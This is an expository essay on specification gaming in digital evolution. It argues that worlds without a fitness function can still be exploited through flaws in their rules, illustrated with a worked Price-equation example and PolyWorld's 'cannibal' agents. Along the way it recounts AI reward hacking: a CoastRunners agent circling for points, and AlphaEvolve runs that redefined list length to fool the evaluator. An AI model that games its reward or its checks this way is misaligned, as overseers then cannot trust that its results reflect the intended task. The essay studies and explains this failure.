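# Exploiting an environment's physics when there is no reward function

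## Selection without a written objective

Digital evolution is evolution that runs inside a computer. It can evolve short programs, the bodies of simulated animals, or lists of numbers that encode robot controllers. Engineers use it to breed solutions to practical problems. Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software to study life in general, use it to watch evolution in an easier setting than nature.

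*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field, takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett three conditions that are sufficient for evolution: things get copied, the copies vary, and some variants survive and reproduce better than others. None of these requires DNA. In a computer, copying can mean duplicating a block of data in memory, and variation can mean randomly changing a few elements of the duplicate. The designer's real choice is how to determine which variants survive and reproduce, and most of what follows depends on that choice.

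### Breeding by a formula, or letting organisms compete

One way to implement selection is to imitate animal breeders, who get faster horses by mating the fastest ones. In digital evolution, the experimenter writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each individual and determines which ones breed. In Lehman and colleagues' example, an experimenter evolving a walking gait for a legged robot might measure how far each controller carries the robot before it falls, then breed the controllers that got farthest. Artificial-life researchers also call this explicit fitness.

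The alternative is natural selection, which uses no formula. Digital organisms are self-copying programs that mutate and compete inside a simulated computer or world. They need scarce resources, such as processor time to run their copying code, memory to hold their offspring, and perhaps simulated food. Some get enough to reproduce and others disappear. An observer can count how many descendants each organism leaves, and this count is called its realised fitness (or implicit fitness). It records how much an organism has reproduced, whereas the score from a fitness function is used to decide which organisms reproduce.

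Competition for scarce resources also attracted researchers because they hoped it would lead to open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new forms without a fixed target. Taylor points out in *Creativity in Evolution* that a fitness function usually sets a fixed peak, and a population that reaches the peak tends to stay there. When organisms compete for memory or processor time, success depends on how well their neighbours do. A program that copies itself quickly among slow rivals may do badly once the rivals have improved, so the population is under pressure to keep changing.

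Results have so far fallen short of hopes. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) reviewed the main systems, including Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1991. It found that they typically produced a burst of activity and then settled into a state where nothing qualitatively new appeared. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) ran twelve populations for 10,000 generations each while gradually removing an external fitness score. Seven stayed active afterwards, meaning that typically at least a tenth of the changes to the genome lasted more than 500 generations. With so few runs, the true rate of staying active could be anywhere between about 30 and 82 percent. In all seven, the complexity of the organisms also levelled off.

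*Genesis* is also a useful reminder of how much a designer goes on writing after deleting the fitness function. Each organism in Sharma's world pays an upkeep charge that rises with the size of its genome:

$$\text{upkeep} = 0.005\,L^{1.5} + \text{other charges}$$

$L$ is the length of the genome, and the other terms depend on other properties of the genome, each with its own weight. Doubling the length multiplies the first term by about 2.8. A regulator tightens or loosens the constraints to keep 70 to 90 percent of the population viable. Survivors are selected by comparing organisms on three internal measures (energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interactions). One organism beats another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. None of this scores performance on a task, but it is still much closer to a breeder's judgement than selection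 in a world where programs simply run out of memory.

In *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, Ray describes a spectrum of control that runs from an experimenter who sets up self-replicating organisms and then only watches to one who controls every aspect of reproduction and selection.

### What it means to game a score

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the objective a designer wrote down without achieving what the designer wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gathered around 60 examples in *Specification gaming*. The most familiar is probably from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward function.

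*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with the game's score as its reward. Most players understand the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would adequately reflect the goal of the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

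The general principle is Goodhart's law, which people usually state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Among players who want to win, scoring points and racing well go together fairly well. A training process that optimizes only for points can produce behaviour that scores well without racing well, and in CoastRunners such behaviour earned more points than racing did.

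The reward function alone does not explain this failure. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection, that the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the track had no lagoon. Because the targets reappear, a reasonable incentive to follow the course also rewards circling. In their view, the reward and the environment's constraints jointly specify the task, and the line between a flaw in one and a flaw in the other is fuzzy.

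Evolution by a fitness function goes wrong in the same way, except that the trick is inherited. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the variants that best exploit a flaw in the fitness function leave the most survivors in each generation, until the population converges on exploiting it. This happens routinely in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model mutates program code and an evaluation function scores the results. A user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) described a run in which the system defined a new type of list and redefined "length" for it. Such tricks remained common even after the developers added a critique agent to look for known loopholes before each run.

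### The claim that an unscored world has nothing to game

In all these cases, the machine's behaviour scores well on a measure without achieving the designer's goal. One could argue that removing the measure also removes this mismatch, and the argument is stronger than it may first appear.

In a world with births and deaths but no score, the number of descendants an organism leaves is its reproductive success, not a proxy for it. Points were only a proxy for racing, which is why the boat could collect them without finishing the race. Goodhart's law doesn't apply in such a world because nobody has made a measure into a target, and there is no evaluator for the organisms to fool. Krakovna and colleagues also worry about reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the stored representation of its objective, for example by hijacking the computer that holds it. This can't happen in a world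 that stores no objective.

Someone who wanted to shape the character of artificial agents might decide against writing a formula for cooperation, because such a formula is hard to write and agents can easily satisfy it without really cooperating. They could instead build a world in which cooperators leave more descendants, and let selection act. They would expect any cooperation that appeared to be there because it helped agents reproduce, not because a scoring rule rewarded it.

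The argument assumes that the score is the only thing the designer writes down, but the standard account of gaming does not assume this. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. An unscored world therefore still has a specification in this sense. It consists of the environment rules, which are everything the designer implements about motion, collisions, memory, energy, birth and death.

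### Where the claim comes from

Two lines of work make the claim attractive, though it appears in neither. The older one is Ray's. In most evolutionary simulations of the time, an organism was a passive data structure that the simulator copied if it passed some test. Ray (1991) argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that this forces the designer to fix the grounds of selection in advance. Organisms that carry their own copying machinery remove that need and are free to "invent their own fitness functions". Ray also held that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection."

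Ray's thesis was about creativity, and if anything he expected organisms in such a world to behave contrary to their designer's hopes. He wrote that freely evolving creatures would discover "means of mutual exploitation" that human designers would never think of, and he counted the parasites and cheats that appeared in Tierra among its achievements. He also expected organisms to exploit the world's machinery, writing of its operating system that "Algorithms will evolve so as to exploit these features to their advantage."

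Ray's safety argument concerned containment rather than scores, and containment is a precaution for something whose behaviour one does not expect to control. Programs that evolved in the native machine code of real computers might turn into viruses or worms, and their changing genotypes could make them difficult to eradicate. He therefore confined evolution to a virtual computer with its own machine language, so that the organisms were only data on the real machine.

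Taylor has since qualified the creative half of the thesis too. Self-reproduction alone does not let organisms discover new ways to exploit one another, because the world must also permit new kinds of interaction. Tierra's language let a program locate, read and run its neighbours' code, and Taylor thinks parasites appeared because specific features of the design made them easy to evolve. If he is right, Ray's organisms invented their fitness functions from materials Ray had supplied, though he had not foreseen the result. Their evolution would then be less creative, and depend more on the environment's rules, than talk of organisms' freedom suggests.

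The other line of work is Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's case against objectives. Its central idea is deception, where following a measure of progress leads a search away from its goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a Chinese finger trap, which you escape by pushing your fingers together, even though pulling them apart seems the obvious move. Similarly, if a formula rewards a two-legged robot for distance, early generations may get better at falling forwards, which does not lead to walking.

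*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), by the same two researchers, extends the point to ambitious goals in general. Humans look nothing like their flatworm ancestors, so a search that rewarded resemblance to humans would have passed over the flatworms. Some of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Users arrived at recognisable cars and butterflies, mostly through pictures that resembled neither. When researchers set pictures from the site as explicit goals, the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again. Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search as a remedy, which rewards behaviour unlike anything seen before, but they cautioned that it was no panacea.

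This is a strong argument about discovery, but it does not apply to gaming, because deception and gaming are nearly opposite failures. Deception leaves a search stuck with a poor score, whereas gaming produces an excellent one, as when the boat outscored the human players. A fixed objective can stop a search from finding interesting things, but what the search finds without one may still not be what the designer wanted.

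Stanley later came nearer to the claim in a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, which the LessWrong review *Liron Shapira vs Ken Stanley on Doom Debates* quotes at length. He declined to call survival and reproduction an objective, because an objective is a target one has not yet reached, whereas "With survive and reproduce, the first cell did that." He prefers to call it a constraint that every member of a lineage has already met. This helps anyone defending the claim, since it is hard to see how an organism could only appear to meet such a constraint. Stanley was not reassured, however. He said in the same debate that "Open-endedness is a different kind of danger" and complained that people who worry about AI keep preparing for optimisers instead.

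*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes the experimenter's ideal objective, which is what the experimenter hopes to get, from the explicit incentives, which are the pressures that drive the search. In ordinary machine learning, the incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended world, the experimenter may hope for intelligence when the only incentive is to survive and reproduce, and the link between the two is speculative. Calling survival an incentive departs from the terminology of Stanley, Lehman's former co-author. Ecoffet and colleagues think this indirect link is harder to control, and suggest that safety problems may be more challenging in open-ended search than in directed search. On this account, removing the score does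 not close the gap between objective and incentive, and may well widen it.

### Three kinds of case

People often retell the documented exploits together, but the exploits differ greatly as evidence about the claim because they come from systems that differ in what, if anything, they score.

Many exploits involve a task score, meaning a reward or fitness function that represents something the designer wanted done. The boat race and AlphaEvolve's redefined lists are examples. Such cases can show that a world has exploitable rules, but they cannot refute the claim that exploits depend on such a score, because in these cases the score is what rewarded the exploit.

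Other systems have no task but do have an intrinsic reward, such as novelty or surprise, computed from the agent's own experience. They are often mistaken for systems without an objective. Dharna and colleagues recount how the programmer Peter Whidden rewarded an agent in the game Pokémon Red for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen, hoping that it would explore. It stopped in the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new screens. The reward did not measure progress in the game, but it was still an objective, and the agent had found an easy way to earn it. This report groups novelty search with these systems because it uses a novelty metric to select which individuals breed.

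Only worlds with births and deaths and nothing else test the claim directly. Tierra is the standard example. Researchers commonly describe fitness in Avida, a related platform that Tierra inspired, as implicit because its programs copy themselves and compete. But a program in Avida can also speed up its reproduction by solving computational problems that the experimenter has chosen. Taylor notes that one well-known study of how complex features evolve rewarded nine such problems of increasing difficulty. A program that exploits those rewards is exploiting a task score, but an Avida run with the rewards switched off can count as a world without a task score.

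## What counts as gaming when nothing is scored

Even when nothing is scored, copying, variation and unequal reproduction are enough to produce behaviour that a world's designer never wanted. Around 1970, George Price devised an equation that makes this precise. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next, and the fitness term in it can be calculated afterwards by counting offspring.

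### Counting fitness afterwards

Imagine a simulated pond whose organisms drift about, eat, and divide when they have eaten enough. The programmer wants food that floats off the eastern edge to reappear in the west, which would keep it evenly spread. Because of a slip in the code, the food stops at the edge and piles up there instead. Some organisms happen to spend more time at the edge than others. Here are five of them, with made-up numbers:

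| Organism | Time at the edge, $z$ | Number of offspring, $w$ | Average time at the edge among its offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| B | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| C | 20% | 2 | 20% |
| D | 30% | 2 | 30% |
| E | 90% | 4 | 80% |

The parents spend 30 percent of their time at the edge on average, and their ten offspring spend 43 percent. Price's equation splits this rise of 13 percentage points into two parts. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as:

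$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $w$ is the number of offspring an organism leaves, and $\bar w$ is its average over the parents, which is 2 in the pond. $z$ is an organism's value for the trait, $\bar z$ is the population's average, and $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in that average from parents to offspring. $\Delta z$ is the difference between an organism's value and the average value of its offspring. E means an average over the parents. Cov is the covariance, which is the average of $wz$ minus $\bar w\bar z$. It is positive when organisms with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

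In the pond, the average of $w$ times $z$ is 94, so the covariance is 94 − (2 × 30) = 34. Dividing by 2 gives a rise of 17 points. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls this part selection and the other part transmission, which covers every way in which offspring differ from their parents. Only E's four offspring differ, each spending 10 points less time at the edge than E, so the average of $w$ times $\Delta z$ over the five parents is −40/5 = −8. Dividing by 2 gives −4. The two parts add up to the 13-point rise.

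The equation follows from bookkeeping alone. Let $p_i$ be organism $i$'s share of the parents, and $s_i$ the share of the offspring that descend from it, so that $s_i = p_i w_i/\bar w$. Organism E is one fifth of the parents, but its offspring are two fifths of the next generation. If $z_i'$ is the average trait value among $i$'s offspring, the change in the mean is:

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum s_i z_i' - \sum p_i z_i = \sum (s_i - p_i)\,z_i + \sum s_i\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

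The sum containing the change in shares equals the selection term, and the sum containing the change in trait values equals the transmission term.

Nobody had to write a score for any of this. Frank writes that "Nature does not intrinsically 'know' of fitness parameters," and points out that the equation can be used in two directions. One can use the fitness of each type to calculate the next generation, or use both generations and a record of who descended from whom to calculate the fitnesses. An experimenter with a fitness function works in the first direction, by writing down the numbers that determine who breeds. The pond's programmer can only work in the second, by counting descendants.

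Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the notation to machine learning and distinguishes the written score from the counted fitness, $w$, which always describes the actual changes in frequency. It matches a written performance function only if that function accounts for everything that affects those frequencies. So $w$ can differ from a written score, and it exists even when there is no score.

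The equation also helps to explain how selection finds a flaw that nobody knows about. Gardner shows that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting straight line of fitness against the trait. In the pond the variance is 1,000 and the slope is 0.034, so each extra percentage point of time at the edge goes with about 0.034 more offspring. If every organism spent the same time at the edge, the variance would be zero and there would be no selection for being there. The first organism to linger at the edge must get there by mutation or accident. After that, a positive slope is enough for selection to favor the edge, even if no organism understands why it is a good place to be.

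Some critics think the equation is empty. Gardner recounts how van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent. Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing by itself but values it as a general definition of selection. The critics have a point here, though, because the equation doesn't explain why E had four offspring. The explanation lies in the food, the edge and the faulty line of code. In a world without a score, such rules are the only place where the designer could have gone wrong.

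### Two sets of rules

The rules the computer ran differed from the ones the programmer had in mind. In a reply to a reader, Krakovna and colleagues make a similar distinction for systems that do have a reward. They assign capturing the idea of the task to what they call the design specification, and mistaken assumptions about the environment to the implementation specification. Dharna and colleagues likewise separate agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment.

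An environment exploit is a behaviour that succeeds only because the implemented rules differ from the ones the designer intended. In a world without a score, a behaviour succeeds if it leads to more descendants. An exploit therefore has high realised fitness under the implemented rules and low realised fitness under the intended ones.

Suppose the programmer corrects the code so that food leaving in the east reappears in the west, and puts copies of the same five organisms in the pond. An organism that stays in one spot now uses up the food around it. A to E leave 2, 3, 2, 2 and 1 offspring. The average is still 2, but the covariance is −16, so selection lowers the average time at the edge by 8 points instead of raising it by 17 as before.

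The definition leaves out some well-known cases of gaming. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over instead. The reward was flawed, but there was no error in the simulated physics to correct, because a real block turns over just as easily.

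### The repair test

The corrected pond is an example of a repair test, in which we change the rule to what the designer meant and see whether the behaviour is still advantageous. The test can give a misleading answer in several ways.

One problem is luck. Organism E might have had four offspring by chance, and the Price equation would still count them towards selection. Gardner's remedy is to define fitness as an organism's expected number of offspring, averaged over all the ways things could have turned out. In a simulation, the experimenter can approximate this by running both versions of the world many times with different random numbers.

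The result also depends on which organisms go into the repaired world. A lineage that has lived at the edge for thousands of generations may have lost the ability to swim, and would then do badly in the repaired pond even if the edge were still a good place to feed. Restarting evolution from the original ancestor avoids this problem, but it tests whether the behaviour would evolve again, which is a different question. Crowding can affect the result too. An edge that is excellent for one organism may be terrible for a thousand, so a fair comparison needs similar crowding in both worlds.

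A repair may also change more than the programmer intended. Returning the trapped food to open water adds food to the rest of the pond. If lingering at the edge then stops being an advantage, it may have depended more on hunger in open water than on the pile there. A second repair, such as deleting food when it reaches the edge and not replacing it, can help separate the two explanations. If lingering stops being an advantage under both repairs, the pile is the more likely cause.

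The hardest problem is that the programmer may have had no clear intention that could be restored. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that most of the false assumptions behind such failures are "details that simply never occurred to the designer". A programmer who never thought about the edge of the pond can say what should happen there only after seeing what the organisms do. Design notes written before the run are therefore better evidence than the programmer's memory. Where nobody wrote anything down, the test may show that a rule matters but not that it was a mistake.

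### Whether there is anything to game

One objection is that the intended rules are a fiction, since the organisms live under the rules that actually run. On this view, they are no more gaming their environment than swifts are when they nest in chimneys. If nobody specified a goal, the organisms can't satisfy its letter while violating its spirit, and calling the pile of food a bug means only that it surprised the programmer.

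It's true that the organism at the edge isn't cheating, and we shouldn't credit it with a plan to get round the rules. But gaming always depends on what a designer wants, with or without a score. The CoastRunners boat did exactly what earned it reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for someone testing a learning algorithm, it doesn't matter whether an agent gets its score through a loophole, and finding one is even a good sign. The loophole is a problem for someone who wants the race finished or the blocks stacked. If gaming in the pond isn't real because it depends on a designer's wishes, then gaming in the boat race isn't real either.

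Surprise also doesn't show whether a behavior exploits an error. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo shocked professional players with its 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, but the move was brilliant play under rules that everyone accepted, so there was nothing to repair. A programmer might notice the pile of food on the first day and leave it for lack of time. The pile would surprise nobody after that, but repairing it would still remove the advantage of being there. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to separate admirable novelty from gaming, and place the two on a spectrum. The repair test doesn't remove that difficulty, because someone still has to say what the rules should have been.

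How much of the objection remains depends on whether the designer wants a particular result. Some designers want almost nothing in particular. Taylor (2002), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems by Evolved Constraints*, used a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours' states. Taylor first used a fitness function to evolve genomes that would steer the grid towards a fixed picture. In most runs, genomes could directly set at most about 12 percent of the grid's 408 cells, so the rest depended on the grid's own dynamics. The best genome in 500 runs matched 84.8 percent of the picture.

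Taylor suggested that it might be more fruitful to let individuals exploit those dynamics "in any way they can", and planned a version in which patterns would persist or perish without any outside standard for a good one. In the first experiments, a program had generated the grid's rules at random. If the new version did the same, it would have no intended physics, so nothing that evolved there could be an exploit. For a designer who intends no particular physics, the claim that an unscored world cannot be gamed is true by definition. The claim doesn't help anyone who hopes for a particular result. Even someone who only wants to watch what evolves usually needs the world to match its description. For example, someone who publishes findings about a pond with evenly spread food needs the food to be evenly spread.

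If the designer of an environment wants a particular outcome, the environment's rules are the specification. Someone who builds a pond to breed good foragers expects good foragers to leave the most descendants there. In terms of the Price equation, they expect foraging skill to covary positively with fitness, $w$. They chose the rules for that reason, much as another experimenter would choose a scoring formula.

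The number of descendants is a proxy for good foraging, and a poor one in a pond where an organism can prosper by lying still at the edge. The argument for unscored worlds overlooks this when it points out, correctly, that the number of descendants is not a proxy for reproductive success. Ray could welcome the parasites in Tierra because he had hoped for little more specific than creative evolution. Someone hoping to evolve something admirable would find it harder to welcome the simulated animals in PolyWorld, which came to live by eating their own young.

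Exploits may be harder to notice without a score. An engineer who sees a score jump to an implausible value has a reason to investigate. In the pond, the first sign of an exploit is a large, healthy population, which gives less reason for suspicion.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

Discussions of AI alignment often treat genetic fitness as the objective on which evolution trained humans, and cite contraception as evidence that humans ended up pursuing something else. Some participants answer that evolution never had such an objective. If a breeder lets only the fastest horses mate, fast horses have high fitness, but the breeder is selecting for speed. The horses' fitness measures how strongly the breeder favours speed. In the wild, weather and predators have a similar effect, and the traits they favour keep changing. On this view, "evolution selects for fitness" is close to a tautology,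 because fit traits are by definition the ones that spread.

*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) argues that, under each of four major definitions, fitness measures the intensity of selection, which would explain why the basic theory of evolution can be stated without mentioning fitness. Philosophers disagree about whether even the definition of selection has to mention fitness. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* contrasts definitions that require differences in fitness with definitions that require a trait to stand in a particular causal relation.

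Selection does not reliably raise average fitness either. R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection seems to imply that it does, because it equates the increase in a population's mean fitness with its genetic variance in fitness, which cannot be negative. But according to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, later work showed that mean fitness can fall, for instance when a trait's success depends on how common it is. In the pond, organisms that shove others away from the food might spread even while the population eats less and leaves fewer offspring.

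Other biologists find it useful to treat fitness as something like a goal. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) defend the idea that organisms act as if they were maximising inclusive fitness, which also counts their effects on relatives. They treat this idea as an organising framework and accept that it is hard to establish in a fully general model. The two camps may partly mean different things by "fitness". *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* distinguishes between fitness as a measurable quantity that explains which traits spread and fitness as a goal that explains why an organism's parts work together.

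Identifying an exploit requires only a measurable quantity. The repair test compares the number of offspring under two sets of rules, and we can compare those numbers without assuming that anything was aiming for a high count. The argument therefore does not change the definition of an exploit.

An organism at the edge really does reproduce but fails to give the programmer good foraging, so the argument rules out treating reproduction as the unscored world's objective and saying that organisms game it. If selection has favoured organisms that spend time at the edge, their descendants have inherited a tendency to go there rather than a general desire for descendants, and they will probably keep going there for some generations after the programmer corrects the code. Anyone who hoped to shape an agent's values through its world would face the same delay, and if the agents had stopped evolving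 by then, the correction might not change them at all.

### Criteria that come back under other names

So far we have assumed that the pond has no score. In a real system, this assumption is worth checking, because a designer can remove the fitness function but still rank organisms elsewhere in the program. Sharma describes Genesis as having "no scalar fitness, no designer-specified objectives", but the program chooses survivors by comparing organisms on its three internal measures.

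Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, defends the description by distinguishing constraints from fitness. The program rejects any offspring whose upkeep charge is above a threshold, whatever its other properties, but no part of the selection process is designed to minimise the charge. That is a fair defence of the threshold, which treats every organism below it alike, but it doesn't cover the comparison between survivors. An organism that gets through because it was more efficient than an otherwise equal rival has been selected by a criterion that Sharma chose.

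The first version of Genesis had an ordinary fitness score based on how quickly organisms acquired energy. The next version reduced the weight of that score to zero over 2,000 generations. But resource acquisition is still one of the three measures in the comparison, so a preference for organisms that gather resources seems to have remained after the score was phased out.

Genesis also keeps an archive of varied genomes, which it reintroduces when novelty falls below a minimum, and it cuts back lineages that become dominant. Sharma says that these mechanisms regulate viability and diversity, not performance. However, a lineage normally becomes dominant by leaving many descendants, so cutting it back overrides realised fitness for the sake of variety, which the designer wanted. A later version adds fitness sharing to protect new designs from "fitter incumbents", and this seems to require a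 numerical measure of fitness.

Sharma plans to go further and evolve whole worlds. Each world would have its own settings for how substances spread and decay and how energy enters. Worlds would reproduce in proportion to the complexity they sustain, so complexity would be their fitness function, and evolution might game it. Sharma's earlier experiments measured complexity by how far a compression algorithm could shrink a record of the organisms' behaviour. Random behaviour compresses badly, so if the new experiment uses the same measure, a world full of organisms that twitch at random could look very complex.

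These may all be sensible ways to keep an artificial population alive and varied. But they limit what we could learn from an exploit in Genesis about worlds without a score, because the organisms might be exploiting the contest rather than the physics. We can check for a contest by looking for any step in a program that compares organisms and picks the better one. A world with only births and deaths has no such step. An organism there dies because it ran out of food, lost its memory space or met something that killed it.

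## Energy and reproduction rules

A simulated world without a reward function still has to limit some resource. In Tierra, Ray treats processor time as the organisms' energy, but many simulated ecologies track energy explicitly. The program adds to an animal's energy store when the animal eats and subtracts from it when the animal acts. A mistake in these rules can let animals live on energy that has no source in the simulation. The clearest example comes from PolyWorld, an ecology that Larry Yaeger built at Apple Computer in the early 1990s.

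### How PolyWorld works

Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994) describes a flat world where food grows at random and walls may divide the ground. A neural network controls each agent. Its inputs are a strip of coloured pixels showing the view ahead, the agent's energy level and a random number. Its seven outputs control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the agent's view and the brightness of its front. Genes set the agent's size, strength, top speed and network layout. The network's connections also change with experience.

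Yaeger programmed the seven actions but let evolution determine when agents use them. Two agents reproduce if their bodies overlap while both are signalling to mate. The program then mixes their genes, adds mutations and places a child in the world. Unlike mating, a fight requires only one of the two agents to attack.

Everything an agent does costs energy. In each time step it spends

$$s\left(\sum_b a_b c_b + n + f\right)$$

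where $a_b$ is how strongly it performs action $b$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $c_b$ is the price of that action. The other terms are the running cost of its brain, $n$, and a fixed drain, $f$. Its strength, $s$, multiplies the whole bill. Other things being equal, an agent that stays put lives more cheaply than one that runs about.

Agents hold this energy in two stores. Eating fills both and activity drains both, but an attack drains only one, which Yaeger calls health energy. An agent dies when its health energy reaches zero, and its body turns into food containing whatever remains in the other store. A well-fed agent that dies in a fight therefore leaves a lot of food.

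### Whether PolyWorld had a score

Some runs in the 1994 paper used a fitness function to get started. The first agents had random genes and often couldn't feed and breed well enough to keep up their numbers. When the population fell below a minimum, the program added agents by creating one at random, crossing two from a list of the fittest so far, or occasionally bringing back the best agent ever. The fitness function rewarded eating, mating, moving, living out a full life span and dying with energy in reserve.

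Once a population could sustain itself through its own births, the program stopped adding agents and, in Yaeger's words, "there is no fitness function except survival." Some runs reached this point with their first random population and never used the ranking. Others never reached it, and Yaeger left them out of the results. *Polyworld* (1993), a text Yaeger wrote for the Ars Electronica festival, puts the scoring phase after self-sufficiency. This is probably a slip, because adding agents makes sense only while the population can't sustain itself.

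Yaeger doesn't say how each of the runs discussed below began, so the ranking may have helped shape the ancestors of some populations. The ranking can't explain why these populations lasted, because by then they were reproducing without it. Later work removed this doubt. In *How evolution guides complexity*, Yaeger (2009) reports that in PolyWorld's normal mode the program calculates the old fitness score only for information. In *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, a doctoral thesis based on PolyWorld, Williams (2019) switched off the start-up procedure because it was a form of artificial selection.

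### The indolent cannibals

The first population to sustain itself was one Yaeger called the "frenetic joggers." Their world had no walls, and an agent that crossed one border reappeared at the opposite one. The joggers ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate. Food and mates were plentiful, so they bumped into enough of both to survive.

The indolent cannibals came next and hardly travelled. They stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with each other, killed each other and ate the dead. Yaeger recalls in *Polyworld Movies*, his annotated collection of recordings, that for a while no other kind of population appeared, "to the point that it began to worry me."

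A flaw in the rules for birth let agents use mating as a source of food. Parents gave up no energy to have a child, yet every newborn started with a good supply. Dead agents became food, so a child could feed its parents or any other agent nearby. Each rule seems reasonable by itself, since a newborn needs energy to get started and a carcass ought to be edible.

An energy budget with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that a newborn holds 100 units of energy, that eating it returns 80, and that two parents together spend 80 between one birth and the next. If they eat the child, their joint account for each birth looks like this:

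| | Parents pay nothing | Parents pay for the child |
|---|---|---|
| Living costs between births | −80 | −80 |
| Energy given to the newborn | 0 | −100 |
| Energy gained by eating it | +80 | +80 |
| Balance | 0 | −100 |

When births are free, the pair breaks even without looking for food. When the parents supply the newborn's 100 units, they lose 100 units per birth. They would do better not to breed, since they would then lose only the 80 units they need to live.

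However, a pair that eats every child leaves no descendants, so easy meals can't fully explain why the cannibals spread. Births that take no energy from the parents also help in a simpler way. In the example, each parent starts life with 100 units and spends 40 between births. Even if it never eats, it can take part in two births before running out, provided that a partner is always at hand. Each pair then leaves two children with 100 units each, and the colony replaces itself without any food. Eating a child provides enough energy for exactly one more birth, which leaves the pair with the same number of surviving children as before. Eating a neighbour's child provides the same energy without the loss of one of the pair's own children.

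If parents supply the energy for their children, their combined 200 units are enough for one birth, which takes 180, but not a second. Without food from elsewhere, each generation would be half the size of the last.

PolyWorld's "cannibal" colonies did not depend on eating the dead. When Yaeger stopped bodies from turning into food, similar colonies still evolved. He concluded that their main advantage was a ready supply of mates, and the 1993 festival text calls the name "cannibal" "somewhat of a misnomer". The common summary, that the animals lived by eating their young, therefore overstates the importance of eating.

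This experiment's implications for the birth rule are less clear, because Yaeger doesn't say whether parents were already giving up energy to their children at the time. If they were not, the energy created with each newborn could have kept the colonies going without any carcasses, as in the example. If they were, the agents must have found enough food growing within reach, and being close to mates was beneficial even without that extra energy.

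### Charging parents for their children

Yaeger fixed this by making each parent give up part of its energy at birth, with a gene setting the fraction. The child starts with the sum of the two contributions. *Polyworld Movies* reports that Yaeger still sometimes saw clusters and moving swarms after this change, but "never again the static, unchanging 'cannibal' populations."

The 1994 paper is a little less categorical, reporting that the old behaviour occasionally reappeared near the corners of the world, sometimes for quite long periods. Agents that steered badly tended to get stuck there, and once several had gathered, each had mates nearby. The two accounts are compatible if these recurrences were local and never took over a whole population.

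Correcting the rules was close to a repair test, and the results were mixed. Staying in one place seems to have been an environment exploit, because it could support a whole population only while births required no energy. Crowding together to find mates was not an exploit, since it remained useful under the corrected rules. One later population combined crowding with foraging. Its small agents drifted across the world in a swarm, which let them find mates nearby and reach new food as the old food ran out.

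The evidence has weaknesses, though. Yaeger gives no counts of runs before and after the repair, and he was changing other parts of the program throughout this period, including the way genes encoded brains. He also warns that many of the early results would be hard to reproduce precisely. The explanation is still convincing because it identifies a source of free energy, and removing that source had the expected effect.

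Williams's later experiments also support Yaeger's explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of the birth rule because their worlds differed from the early ones in many other ways. In one set of ten runs, parents passed between 20 and 80 percent of their health energy to each child, and the agents evolved to gather where food grew. Bodies left no food in those runs, so agents could not live by cannibalism. In other experiments, Williams made bodies edible again, and agents still relied little on fighting to survive. Williams suggests this may be because fighting uses so much energy.

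Carcasses could also introduce energy that no agent had supplied. PolyWorld lets the user set a minimum amount of food for a dead body, which applies even if the agent had less energy left. The body of an agent that starved could then contain more energy than the agent had when it died. Yaeger reports no population that lived on this difference, but the setting shows how easily a second energy leak could remain after the first was fixed.

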